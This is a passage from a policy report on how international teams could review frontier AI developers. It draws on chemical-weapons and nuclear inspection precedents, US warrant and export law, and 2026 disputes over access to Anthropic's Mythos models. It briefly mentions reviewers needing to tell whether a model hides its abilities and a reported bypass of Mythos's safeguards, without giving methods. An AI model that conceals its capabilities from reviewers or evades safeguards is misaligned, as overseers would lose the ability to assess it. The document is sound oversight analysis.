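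Britain's commercial interests may be harder to keep apart from its reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. They also want it to help British assurance firms, which check AI systems for a fee, win more business. If the institute did both, it might find fault with a developer and British firms might then sell that developer the remedy. The government has also signed a memorandum with Anthropic on using Claude in public services, according to IT Pro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*. If the institute reviews Anthropic while another department is negotiating to buy from the company, the institute and that department should at least have separate ministers.

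## The case for a treaty secretariat

A mixed team under British leadership would need the developer's agreement, and in practice the US government's, for every review. Under a treaty, each member state could consent once, by ratifying it, and the secretariat would then choose which developers to visit and when. In September 2026 an informal White House request was enough to interrupt British testing for 17 days. A government bound by a treaty could still turn a team away, but it would be breaking a public promise to every other member.

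Advance consent would also bring American and Chinese developers under the same rules, without either government having to invite the other's experts first and hope for something in return. The secretariat's reviewers would not take fees from a developer or work for a single government. States have already accepted similar terms for one private industry.

### Chemical inspectors in private plants

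The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, including the United States and China. Many chemicals that go into weapons also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and ink. The convention therefore covers commercial plants as well as weapons factories, and the OPCW, its permanent organisation in The Hague, sends inspectors to both.

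The process starts with a declaration. Every member state must have a national authority, an office that deals with the OPCW abroad and with companies at home. Britain's is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, whose *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes to Parliament how it handles declarations, inspections and licences. Companies that deal in listed chemicals above set quantities report to their national authority. So do plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of many unlisted organic chemicals, because these plants might be convertible to weapons production. The state then sends the OPCW "annual declarations regarding the relevant chemicals and facilities", a duty quoted in the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

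The OPCW picks plants from these declarations. It must give the state at least 48 hours' notice before inspectors reach a plant that handles the more dangerous commercial chemicals, and 120 hours for most others. The host state cannot choose the date, but it can reject inspectors from a list the OPCW circulates beforehand, as long as it does so before receiving notice of a particular visit.

At the plant, managers brief the inspectors and show them around, with government escorts present. The inspectors check that the declaration is accurate and look for signs of weapons chemicals. They have up to four days at the more sensitive plants and one day at the rest, unless the host agrees to more. At many plants, inspectors who want to see areas outside the declared units must first agree with the host government on how much access they will have.

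The convention also provides for "managed access", which lets a host protect secrets while still admitting inspectors. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers or limit the inspectors to a few rooms that they pick at random. If it withholds something relevant, it has to make a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way. The convention sets out these techniques in most detail for challenge inspections, which one state can request when it suspects another of cheating.

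The team discusses its preliminary findings with the hosts before it leaves and writes a factual report within ten days. The state may attach comments, and the OPCW's Director-General receives the report with any comments within 30 days of the visit. The report stays confidential.

Even when states have permanently consented to inspections, they decide each year how many to pay for. The OPCW planned 200 industrial inspections in each of 2024 and 2025, including 130 at plants that make unlisted chemicals, down from its usual 241 before the pandemic. It expected to return to 241 in 2026, and in March of that year the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) still supported the increase.

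Host countries need preparation too. Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness* describes a course for 33 people from 11 countries. An AI treaty would need similar training, because few governments have officials who could escort a foreign team through a developer's offices and judge which requests were reasonable.

The precedent has an important weakness because OPCW inspectors look for weapons rather than safety hazards, so a plant with a badly maintained boiler could pass. Governments have been much less willing to accept compulsory inspection for safety. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which they negotiated after Chernobyl, only requires them to write national reports and question one another about them, and it gives inspectors no right to enter a reactor.

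Frontier AI falls between the two. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent is a security concern much like a chemical plant, while a fault in a company's monitoring of its own AI agents is more like the boiler. States might therefore accept compulsory checks for weapons-related capabilities well before they accept a full safety review.

### Consent or warrant in the United States

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds governments, so ratification alone did not oblige American companies to admit inspectors. Congress addressed this in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, and the Commerce Department wrote the detailed rules for industry.

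When the OPCW announces a routine visit, American officials first ask the plant's owner or operator for consent. If the company refuses, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. It has to show, among other things, that the plant is subject to inspection under the convention and that the OPCW selected it properly, but it does not have to show that the company has done anything wrong. A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The warrants keep the inspections within the constitutional limits on searches.

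A chemical company that refuses an inspection can expect officials to return with a warrant. If it wilfully blocks an authorised inspection, it breaks the law and risks a penalty. Its consent therefore matters much less than NextEra's did at Seabrook.

Congress also let the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security and barred samples from leaving the country for analysis. A company can sue the US government if an OPCW employee leaks its confidential business information. These terms weaken the treaty somewhat, since other countries can copy the exceptions, but they probably made industry and the Senate more willing to accept it.

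Much of this would carry over to AI. Congress could require developers to declare their frontier models and largest data centres, and let officials escort a treaty team on inspections with consent or a warrant. The Commerce Department already has experience with both foreign inspectors and frontier models, because it handles the chemical industry's declarations and houses CAISI.

### What the AI proposals would inspect

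Several researchers have proposed treaties or agencies for AI, but the inspectors in these proposals would examine different things, and some would never visit a developer.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. It would grow in five phases. National institutes would first test frontier models and build up their network, and governments would agree on safeguards at the international AI summits. The agency would then begin monitoring, at first by comparing companies' promises with what they published and what independent auditors found, and finally by visiting data centres.

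Those visits would be narrow. Inspectors might examine a few randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest clusters to check that nobody had tampered with the devices that monitor them remotely. This could help reveal a secret training run, but the agency would need a separate right to visit the developer's offices to review safety there.

Belfield would support the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states that failed to meet its safeguards. The agreement is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states without IAEA safeguards. The plan relies on frontier AI continuing to need enormous computing power, and Belfield accepts that it would lose much of its appeal if developers found a way to build frontier AI with much less.

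In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose that an international organisation inspect governments instead of companies. It would certify a country if its laws met international standards and its regulators could enforce them. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could stop selling chips to those countries. Certification might also require members to write these trade restrictions into their own law, so that enforcement would happen by default.

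Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each state supervises its airlines and airports, so it doesn't have to inspect every aircraft itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses foreign regulators and can ban a country's airlines from the United States if the regulator falls short.

Under the AI version, national regulators would license developers, large data centres and any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations. The international body would monitor a company directly only if the company's government asked it to, mainly as a service to countries that could not afford their own regulator. This would make the treaty easier for the United States to accept, but it would leave oversight of the most important companies to their home governments. The United States would also have to create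 a licensing system before it could be certified. In effect, the proposal would subject AI developers to a compulsory national inspectorate, as nuclear operators already are, and an OSART-style mission could then supplement it.

The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, comes closest to a safety review of a developer. Governments would agree on a threshold of computing power, and models above it would undergo three kinds of audit:

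- AI safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model during development, with some access to its inner workings.
- Accredited private auditors could check the developer's information security.
- Accredited private auditors could also examine its governance, including how it manages risk and whether it has a strong safety culture.

If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make the developer pause work on it. The treaty would cover both military and civilian models. Its proponents think it could work only if the United States and China joined.

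The governance audit would most resemble an OSART mission, but the plan might send few foreigners into companies. Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own jurisdiction, and would then have to accept one another's results. For example, a British official might read CAISI's conclusions about OpenAI without being able to repeat the test.

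The most intrusive proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban research into more capable AI and training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than some leading models used in 2025.

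Developers could still carry out supervised training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. The state would have to submit the training code and data beforehand, and an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors would check that the code used only permitted techniques, but they could not take away data or storage devices. The two countries could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, including former AI developers.

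Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. States would register these clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. This is much like a chemical declaration, except that states would count chips instead of tonnes.

The draft also borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state would have 24 hours to admit the team and would face no more than 20 such inspections a year. But the draft treaty's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve each one by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. The chemical treaty's rules make inspections harder to block, because its council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. But no state requested a challenge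 inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because accusing another state of cheating can do serious diplomatic damage.

This treaty would give foreign reviewers more access than any other proposal, but its purpose is to stop frontier development. A government that wants its companies to keep building better models while outsiders check how safely they do it could adopt the inspection rules without the ban.

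### Tools from nuclear safeguards

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assessed whether 24 tools of the IAEA's safeguards department, which looks for diverted nuclear material, could work for AI. She asked how technically difficult each would be, whether it would require countries to cooperate, who would want to use it and how soon it could start.

| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility |
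|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System, a database of public material that collects new items twice a day | A public database of model releases, research papers, patents, company statements and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme, through which states supply more than their agreements require | Extra reports from developers on incidents, outside audits and attempts to break their models' safeguards | Medium |
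| Physical Inventory Listing, a compulsory list of all nuclear material at a site | A confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low |

The database rates highest because researchers could build it without permission from any government or company, while the hardware list rates lowest because it needs an international body with the power to demand it. Although the database is the easiest tool, it would reveal the least about what happens inside a developer. It could still help a review team decide where to go and what to ask.

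Krawec's most useful lesson for a secretariat may be that the IAEA checks its sources against each other. Its analysts compare what a state declares with what inspectors find and what appears in public, so a false declaration goes unnoticed only if it is consistent with both. An AI secretariat could begin with public information and voluntary reports, then add inspections once a treaty allowed them. Krawec suggests starting with an international research programme on verification, perhaps within an existing body such as the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries.

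### Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments were already holding talks on AI in September 2026. Talks like these can produce useful results, such as a way for governments to warn each other of accidents, without opening any company to inspection.

Both governments' existing arrangements are domestic. Neither the White House accord nor China's rules on generative AI give the other country's reviewers a right to enter.

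The negotiators could start with a trial. While governments were drafting the Chemical Weapons Convention in the late 1980s, many staged practice inspections at their own chemical plants to learn what inspectors needed to see and which information companies needed to protect. American and Chinese officials could each do the same at one developer in their own country, with domestic staff playing the foreign inspectors. They could then share what they had learned about the procedure without having to reveal anything about their models.

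### Slow treaties and fast models

Negotiators spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention. It opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, but the United States did not submit its industrial declarations until 2000. Similarly, Belfield points out that the IAEA adopted its model agreement on inspections about 13 years after its founding. Leading AI developers would replace their AI models many times in such a period.

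Technical limits would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a threshold of 10²⁴ operations would have to drop to about 10²³ within two years to keep covering models of the same ability.

A treaty can deal with part of this by writing the right of access into its text and leaving technical details to the secretariat. In the institute's draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a faster procedure for technical changes, though it can still be slow. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members took until November 2019 to agree to add that family of chemicals to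 the convention's lists, and the change took effect in June 2020.

States could also begin without a treaty. Trager and colleagues note that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which monitors elections, has never had a founding treaty. They suggest that governments settle the structure of an AI organisation within six months of a summit and develop the standards separately. A small group of states could start and let others join. Starting without a treaty would be quicker, but members could more easily abandon their promises, so some of the benefit of consenting in advance would be lost.

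A government can negotiate a treaty while its companies carry out the White House accord, so it need not choose between them. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, considers the accord better than waiting for an international agreement. He has a point about timing, since no treaty could produce a review by the administration's 31 December deadline for hiring auditors. The auditors' experience would also help negotiators decide what a treaty team should see.

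The accord also cannot replace a treaty for anyone outside the United States. It places no duty on Chinese developers and gives other governments no right to a report. If American companies slowed down to fix a problem their auditors had found, they would have no assurance that competitors in China were doing the same. Sacks's argument works best against people who would put off domestic reviews until a treaty existed, and none of the four proposals requires such a delay.

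### Refusal by the great powers

A treaty without the United States would miss most of the leading developers, and one without China would leave American companies complaining that they were open to review while their Chinese rivals were not. The political climate for a treaty is poor. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes the international framework for arms control as "under pressure". Scher and colleagues concede that the will to adopt their agreement does not exist, and Belfield expects an agency of American allies, without China.

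An allied agency could still review most of the American companies if the United States joined. The agency might also draw China in later if membership brought access to chips, although Beijing could just as easily see it as another attempt to hold China back.

Great powers have changed their minds about inspectors before. The Soviet Union resisted on-site inspections for much of the Cold War, then accepted compulsory challenge inspections in the chemical weapons talks in 1987. The same year, it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with the United States. Under that treaty, Soviet inspectors continuously monitored the gates of a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, owned by the private company Hercules, while Americans did the same at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. The inspectors could check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but they had no general right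 to move around inside the plant.

The United States has already let its main rival station inspectors at a private American company for years, because it got the same access in return and both sides knew exactly what the inspectors were looking for. An AI treaty could offer reciprocal access fairly easily. Specifying what inspectors should look for would be harder, because dangerous models, unlike missiles, have no known size.

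### Leaks to rivals

Trager and colleagues think secrets would probably spread if an international body examined the most advanced developers. Inspectors might learn training methods, and hackers might steal the secretariat's files. States with weaker AI industries could also use their seats in the organisation to learn from the leaders, as some historians believe happened at the IAEA. These risks are the main reason the certification plan leaves companies to their own regulators.

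Chemical plants have secrets too, and managed access has protected them well enough for inspections to continue for decades. It may not protect AI developers' secrets as well. An inspector can often confirm that a plant is not making nerve agent without learning how it makes its paint so cheaply, but a reviewer who wants to know whether a model is hiding its abilities may need to understand how the company trained it.

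The pharmaceutical industry is probably a closer match for AI developers, because so much of its value lies in knowledge that a visitor could carry away. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. AI developers could also lobby against a treaty that demanded full access.

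Negotiators would therefore do better to ask for less access at first and leave out the models' architecture. A treaty team could work only on the company's machines and take home only its written findings. Each state could reject individual inspectors in advance, as it can at the OPCW, and its own experts could carry out the most sensitive tests while the foreign team watched. A company would still risk leaks, but the US government could agree to compensate it for them, as it already does for chemical firms.

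## Whose permission an international team needs

The five sponsors differ first in whose permission they can obtain. A developer can admit a foreign team, but it may break American law by showing the team its technology. A government can order a developer to admit the team, but only on the government's own territory and, in the United States, usually only with a judge's approval if the company objects. A review that crosses borders may also need the agreement of cloud providers, customers and other states.

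### What the company controls

Most of what reviewers want to see belongs to the company. It can keep outsiders out of its offices and computer systems, and trade-secret law protects its training methods as long as the company takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. Reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement can study a method without ending that protection, but publishing the method in their report would end it. This is partly why developers bargain hard over redactions.

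A general invitation does not settle what reviewers may see. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. An auditor may need access to a model's inner workings, training processes, governance records and staff, as well as figures on how the company divides its computing power. A company can agree to some of these and refuse others. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the team read it, on site and under a stricter confidentiality agreement.

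The company also holds data it has no right to share freely. Its contracts may bar it from showing outsiders its business customers' data, and European privacy law restricts what it can do with personal information about users in the EU. Reviewers can avoid many of these restrictions by working with test accounts, but a team investigating a real accident may need the original logs. A developer that rents computing power can give reviewers a login, but the cloud provider decides who enters the data center, and it has commitments to the other customers whose machines are there.

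Employees also have some say, because a company can release its engineers from their confidentiality agreements and encourage them to talk, but it can't make them candid. If the company refuses to release them, an engineer who talks anyway takes a personal risk. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general or federal authorities, but a visiting foreign team isn't one of those recipients.

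### What the home government controls

American export law applies inside the United States as well as at the border. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreigner in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. Officials call this a "deemed export", and a conversation or a look at a screen can count as one. A similar rule applies abroad, so an engineer in London might need a US licence to explain controlled American technology to a Japanese colleague.

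Whether a review needs a licence depends on what the team will see and where its members come from. Published research is exempt, and much of an ordinary safety review, such as reading incident procedures, may involve no controlled technology. But the government can quickly impose a new requirement. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that a 2018 law lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such notices to firms selling chip technology to China.

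On 12 June 2026 it apparently used this power against Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that the company would need a licence to export or re-export two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or to transfer them within the country, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *White House Bars Foreign Nationals From Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI* (Day, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the order covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own employees. Just Security called the breadth of the order unprecedented. The government never published its legal reasoning, so the link to the 2018 law is an inference from Lutnick's role.

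An order this broad would make an OSART-style team impossible, because the IAEA excludes nationals of the host country from its teams and the June order would have excluded all foreign nationals. The order would also have kept Anthropic's foreign engineers from demonstrating the models to a reviewer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need internal controls that check users' nationality. A sponsor should likewise establish every reviewer's nationality before it asks for access.

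Classified work is harder still, because a foreign reviewer normally cannot get an American security clearance. The company cannot waive this rule, even for results about its own model. The government can also quietly stop a visit by refusing a visa, and American courts seldom review a consular officer's refusal. A British reviewer might attend a week of meetings as a business visitor, but several months at a desk inside the company could require permission to work.

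### When a government can replace the company's consent

In September 1975 an inspector from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, asked to inspect the working areas of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The agency's selection process had picked the firm, and nobody had complained about it. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant and turned the inspector away when he had none. A federal statute allowed such inspections without a warrant, but in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled five to three that this part of the statute violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.

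Agencies can still meet the ruling's requirements fairly easily. An inspector must show a judge that the agency chose the business under a general enforcement plan with neutral criteria, but does not need evidence that the company has broken the law. If Congress authorised safety inspections of AI developers, an agency could meet this test by, for example, visiting every company above a certain size once a year. It would have more trouble justifying a sudden visit to a company whose chief executive had just criticised the president.

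In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only four closely regulated industries that it had exempted from the warrant requirement: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. It refused to add hotels, although Los Angeles already licensed and regulated them. AI developers are now regulated much less than those hotels were, and the case suggests that a licensing law alone might not bring them within the exemption.

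A warrant can let inspectors enter a site and examine records, but it does not oblige an engineer to explain which records matter. Congress could authorise subpoenas for documents and testimony, though companies can challenge the subpoenas in court. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated a company's trade secrets as property, so a government that promises to keep them confidential and then discloses them may owe compensation. An agency that passed a developer's training methods to a foreign team could face such a claim.

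The government's permission can therefore replace the company's if Congress has passed a suitable law and, where the company objects, a judge issues a warrant. American chemical plants already admit treaty inspectors on these terms. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a narrower requirement that qualified third parties test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The government would have the power to block a release. Developers could then not refuse tests of their models, but they would not necessarily have to let anyone into their offices.

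No country can enforce its laws on another's territory without permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this rule in the *Lotus* case of 1927. A British statute could penalise an American developer's business in Britain for refusing an inspection, but it could not authorise British officials to enter a building in California.

### A hypothetical company in four jurisdictions

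Suppose a developer has its headquarters in San Francisco, a research office in London, rented computing in Switzerland and customers in the EU. It invites a team of British, Japanese and French experts to review its safety. Even if the company agrees to everything, others could stop parts of the visit.

| Activity | Could the company block it? | Could the US government block it? | Who else could block it? |
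|---|---|---|---|
| Testing through the public interface | Yes, by closing the team's accounts | Yes, with an export order like the one in June | Hardly anyone in practice |
| Reading internal safety documents | Yes | Yes, if they contain controlled technology or classified results | Customers and suppliers, over their own confidential material |
| Interviewing staff | Yes, by holding staff to their confidentiality agreements | Yes, over controlled technology, or by refusing visas for San Francisco | The employee; Britain, by refusing a foreign reviewer entry to the country |
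| Examining model weights | Yes | Yes, by requiring a licence | The cloud provider and Switzerland, if the team uses the copy there |
| Visiting the data centre | Usually, because the provider would want its customer's agreement | Only over American technology that the team would see | The cloud provider and Switzerland |

The company can reduce the number of permissions it needs by choosing where the review happens. It can copy the weights and documents to San Francisco, where neither Switzerland nor the cloud provider has much say. Moving the review to London would remove the need for American visas, but US export law would still apply to the technology. The Japanese and French members, unlike the British ones, would have to meet British entry rules.

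The data centre is the only part that the company cannot move. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it an offence to perform official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission. It is debatable whether a voluntary visit by British officials would count as an official act, so a sensible sponsor would ask the Swiss government first. A private team like METR's would run less risk of breaking this law.

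Some checks might not require a visit. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, which would reply late if they were busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether a chip was in use but not what it was computing. That would protect the privacy of the provider's other customers, but it would reveal nothing about the developer's safety practices.

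The EU also has some rights because the company has customers there. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to evaluate whether frontier models deployed in the EU have adequate safeguards, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Under the EU's AI Act, the office can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts. The company would then be legally required to cooperate, but an American export order could forbid it to do so. It might stop selling the model in Europe as a result.

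### Who received Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models put several of these permissions to the test in 2026. In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding software weaknesses. Selected organisations, most of them American, could use it through Project Glasswing. The foreign bodies that asked for access mainly wanted to test the model or prepare their defences, which is much less than a full safety review of Anthropic.

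UK AISI was the first foreign institute known to have tested Mythos Preview. In the institute's April evaluation, the model became the first to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, spoke to Anthropic and learned how the model worked but could not test it directly, The Decoder reports. The AI Office could not test it either, as its director, Lucilla Sioli, confirmed to IAPP.

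Washington was already trying to limit access. That spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies to the programme, for a total of roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials cited security and a shortage of computing power. The concern about computing power was presumably that the government's own use of Mythos would suffer, and it had little to do with foreign reviewers.

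In May the European Commission, still seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, planned a visit to the company in San Francisco. A person familiar with the matter said that any EU access would probably need American approval (The Star's *EU girds for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* (2026)). Quartz, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic requires clearance from Washington before giving foreign governments access. But The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* notes that OpenAI had shared its most advanced cyber model with EU authorities that month, so Anthropic's own caution may explain some of the difference between the two companies.

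The talks seemed to have worked by 1 June, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, would join Project Glasswing. A source told Agence Europe that European officials first had to set up a framework for using the model securely.

The export order followed on 12 June. An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, but cut off all customers that night to ensure it complied. Two weeks later the government let it supply Mythos 5 only to selected American companies and agencies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the order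 on 30 June.

On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation to ENISA had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). That was more than three months after the offer. The export order lasted only 18 days, so it cannot explain the whole delay, and the work on secure access probably accounts for some of it. The agency was also a version behind, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 nine days before ENISA got access. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* adds that nobody had explained what would happen if ENISA found a serious problem.

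Britain lost its privileged position with the same release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit it to UK AISI. The company did not publicly explain the decision, which came to light about two weeks before Politico reported the White House's request to withhold new models.

It is unclear whether the US government was also behind Anthropic's decision. A senior official defended the September request by saying that testing in the United States first had "been our policy with every new frontier model", according to Stan. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it also said it was working with the US government to widen access. But at about the same time, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. American agencies may have already finished testing Astra, the government may have applied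 its policy unevenly, or Anthropic may have acted on its own.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI came under pressure. In June the White House asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) found that being a US ally did not guarantee access. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, said on LinkedIn that Washington could see a British-led network of safety institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

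The government used a formal order for only 18 days of this dispute and otherwise relied on objections and requests. Companies complied with several of these, perhaps because the June order had shown what could happen if they didn't. So a sponsor that checks only whether it needs an export licence may still find that a developer won't proceed without the US government's informal approval.

### Which sponsors can obtain which permissions

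A developer that sponsors its own review can give its own consent and ask its cloud provider and customers for theirs, but it cannot bind any government. This has caused little trouble with METR because the law places few limits on showing American technology to Americans. The same invitation to a British or Japanese organisation would depend on the US government's attitude at the time.

An industry body has the same gap, but it could make the private permissions easier to arrange. Google, Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum and own many of the data centres that other developers rent. They could agree on a standard contract clause that admits accredited reviewers, so that each developer would not have to negotiate access separately.

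The US government can clear the most difficult obstacles to reviewing an American company, although it would still need to ask Switzerland for permission if the review covered a data centre there. If the US government requested the review itself, the company would also have little reason to fear punishment for cooperating.

A foreign safety institute has its own government's support, which helps at the London office but hardly at all in San Francisco. Working with CAISI would improve its chances, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issues the relevant export licences. But this would not guarantee permission, as Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI when Lutnick sent his letter. The institute would do better to get written clearance for named reviewers and activities, with a promise that it will last until the review ends.

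A treaty secretariat is the only sponsor that could obtain several governments' permission in advance. Each member would still have to make its export and visa rules consistent with its promise, and the treaty would not cover a data centre in a country that had not joined.

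## What a developer risks by refusing

A developer can refuse a review even when the sponsor has every government's permission, and it may face no consequences for refusing. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, the institute had no penalty to impose. Goodwill and reputation were enough to get METR into Anthropic and OpenAI, but both companies wanted the visits. To get into an unwilling company, a sponsor needs leverage or help from someone who has it.

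### How far reputation goes

A developer that volunteers for reviews may build a stronger reputation in the long run, according to Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. Customers with sensitive data may trust it more, and competitors may feel less pressure to rush out untested models. But reviewers could embarrass the company by getting something wrong or leaking what they see. The fees and the demands on managers' time also fall hardest on small developers.

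A company with good safety practices has more reason to accept a review than a company with something to hide. If reputation is the only incentive, the companies that accept will probably be mostly those that least need a review.

The risk to a developer's reputation also depends on outsiders noticing the refusal. Anthropic gave no public explanation for withholding Mythos 5.1, and a customer who did not follow the news would never have known. Disclosure laws can help buyers see which developers had no outside evaluation, though many will still choose the most capable model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

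### Release permits, contracts, chips and insurance

Control over permission to release a model is the strongest leverage, because a developer that loses permission immediately starts losing sales to competitors. Only governments have this control. The American export order of June 2026 took two Anthropic models off the market within hours, and the bills before Congress would give such powers a stronger legal basis. A foreign government can close only its own market, so its leverage grows with the developer's sales there.

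Governments are also customers, and could make a review a condition of buying. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a small sum for companies of this size. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to lift its limits on their use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic still did not give way. The dispute was not about safety reviews, but it suggests that a developer with plenty of private customers can withstand losing a government one.

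Several governments have some control over advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of those used to train frontier models, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them with machines from ASML in the Netherlands. The United States restricts exports of the chips, and the Dutch government requires licences for exports of ASML's most advanced machines. Belfield's proposed agency and the certification plan by Trager and colleagues would both use such restrictions to enforce a treaty. The restrictions would work slowly, since a developer could keep using the chips it already had. They would also be hard to aim at a single company, because cutting supplies to TSMC would hurt all its customers. Cloud providers could target individual developers by renting computing power only to those that accept reviews, but the largest providers also build AI models or invest in companies that do.

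Insurers helped make INPO's inspections almost unavoidable for nuclear operators, but AI developers have no comparable duty to insure. The risk of lawsuits may matter more to them. A revised EU product liability directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the company can try to rebut this. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a developer that refused a review would still face little risk of a claim from a business that had only lost profits. Liability can also discourage reviews, because a claimant's lawyers can ask to see a critical report.

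Stock exchanges and their regulators can require outside scrutiny as a condition of listing. A company that refuses a financial audit cannot keep its shares on an American exchange. No exchange yet requires an AI safety review, but the United States has used the threat of delisting to get its inspectors into China.

### The EU's powers over foreign developers

The EU has more legal leverage over American developers than any other foreign government. Its AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever those companies are based, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. These models can perform many different tasks, and the Act places its strictest duties on developers of the most advanced ones, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". Those developers have had to assess and reduce such risks since August 2025.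 The AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers, which the office can use in order of severity:

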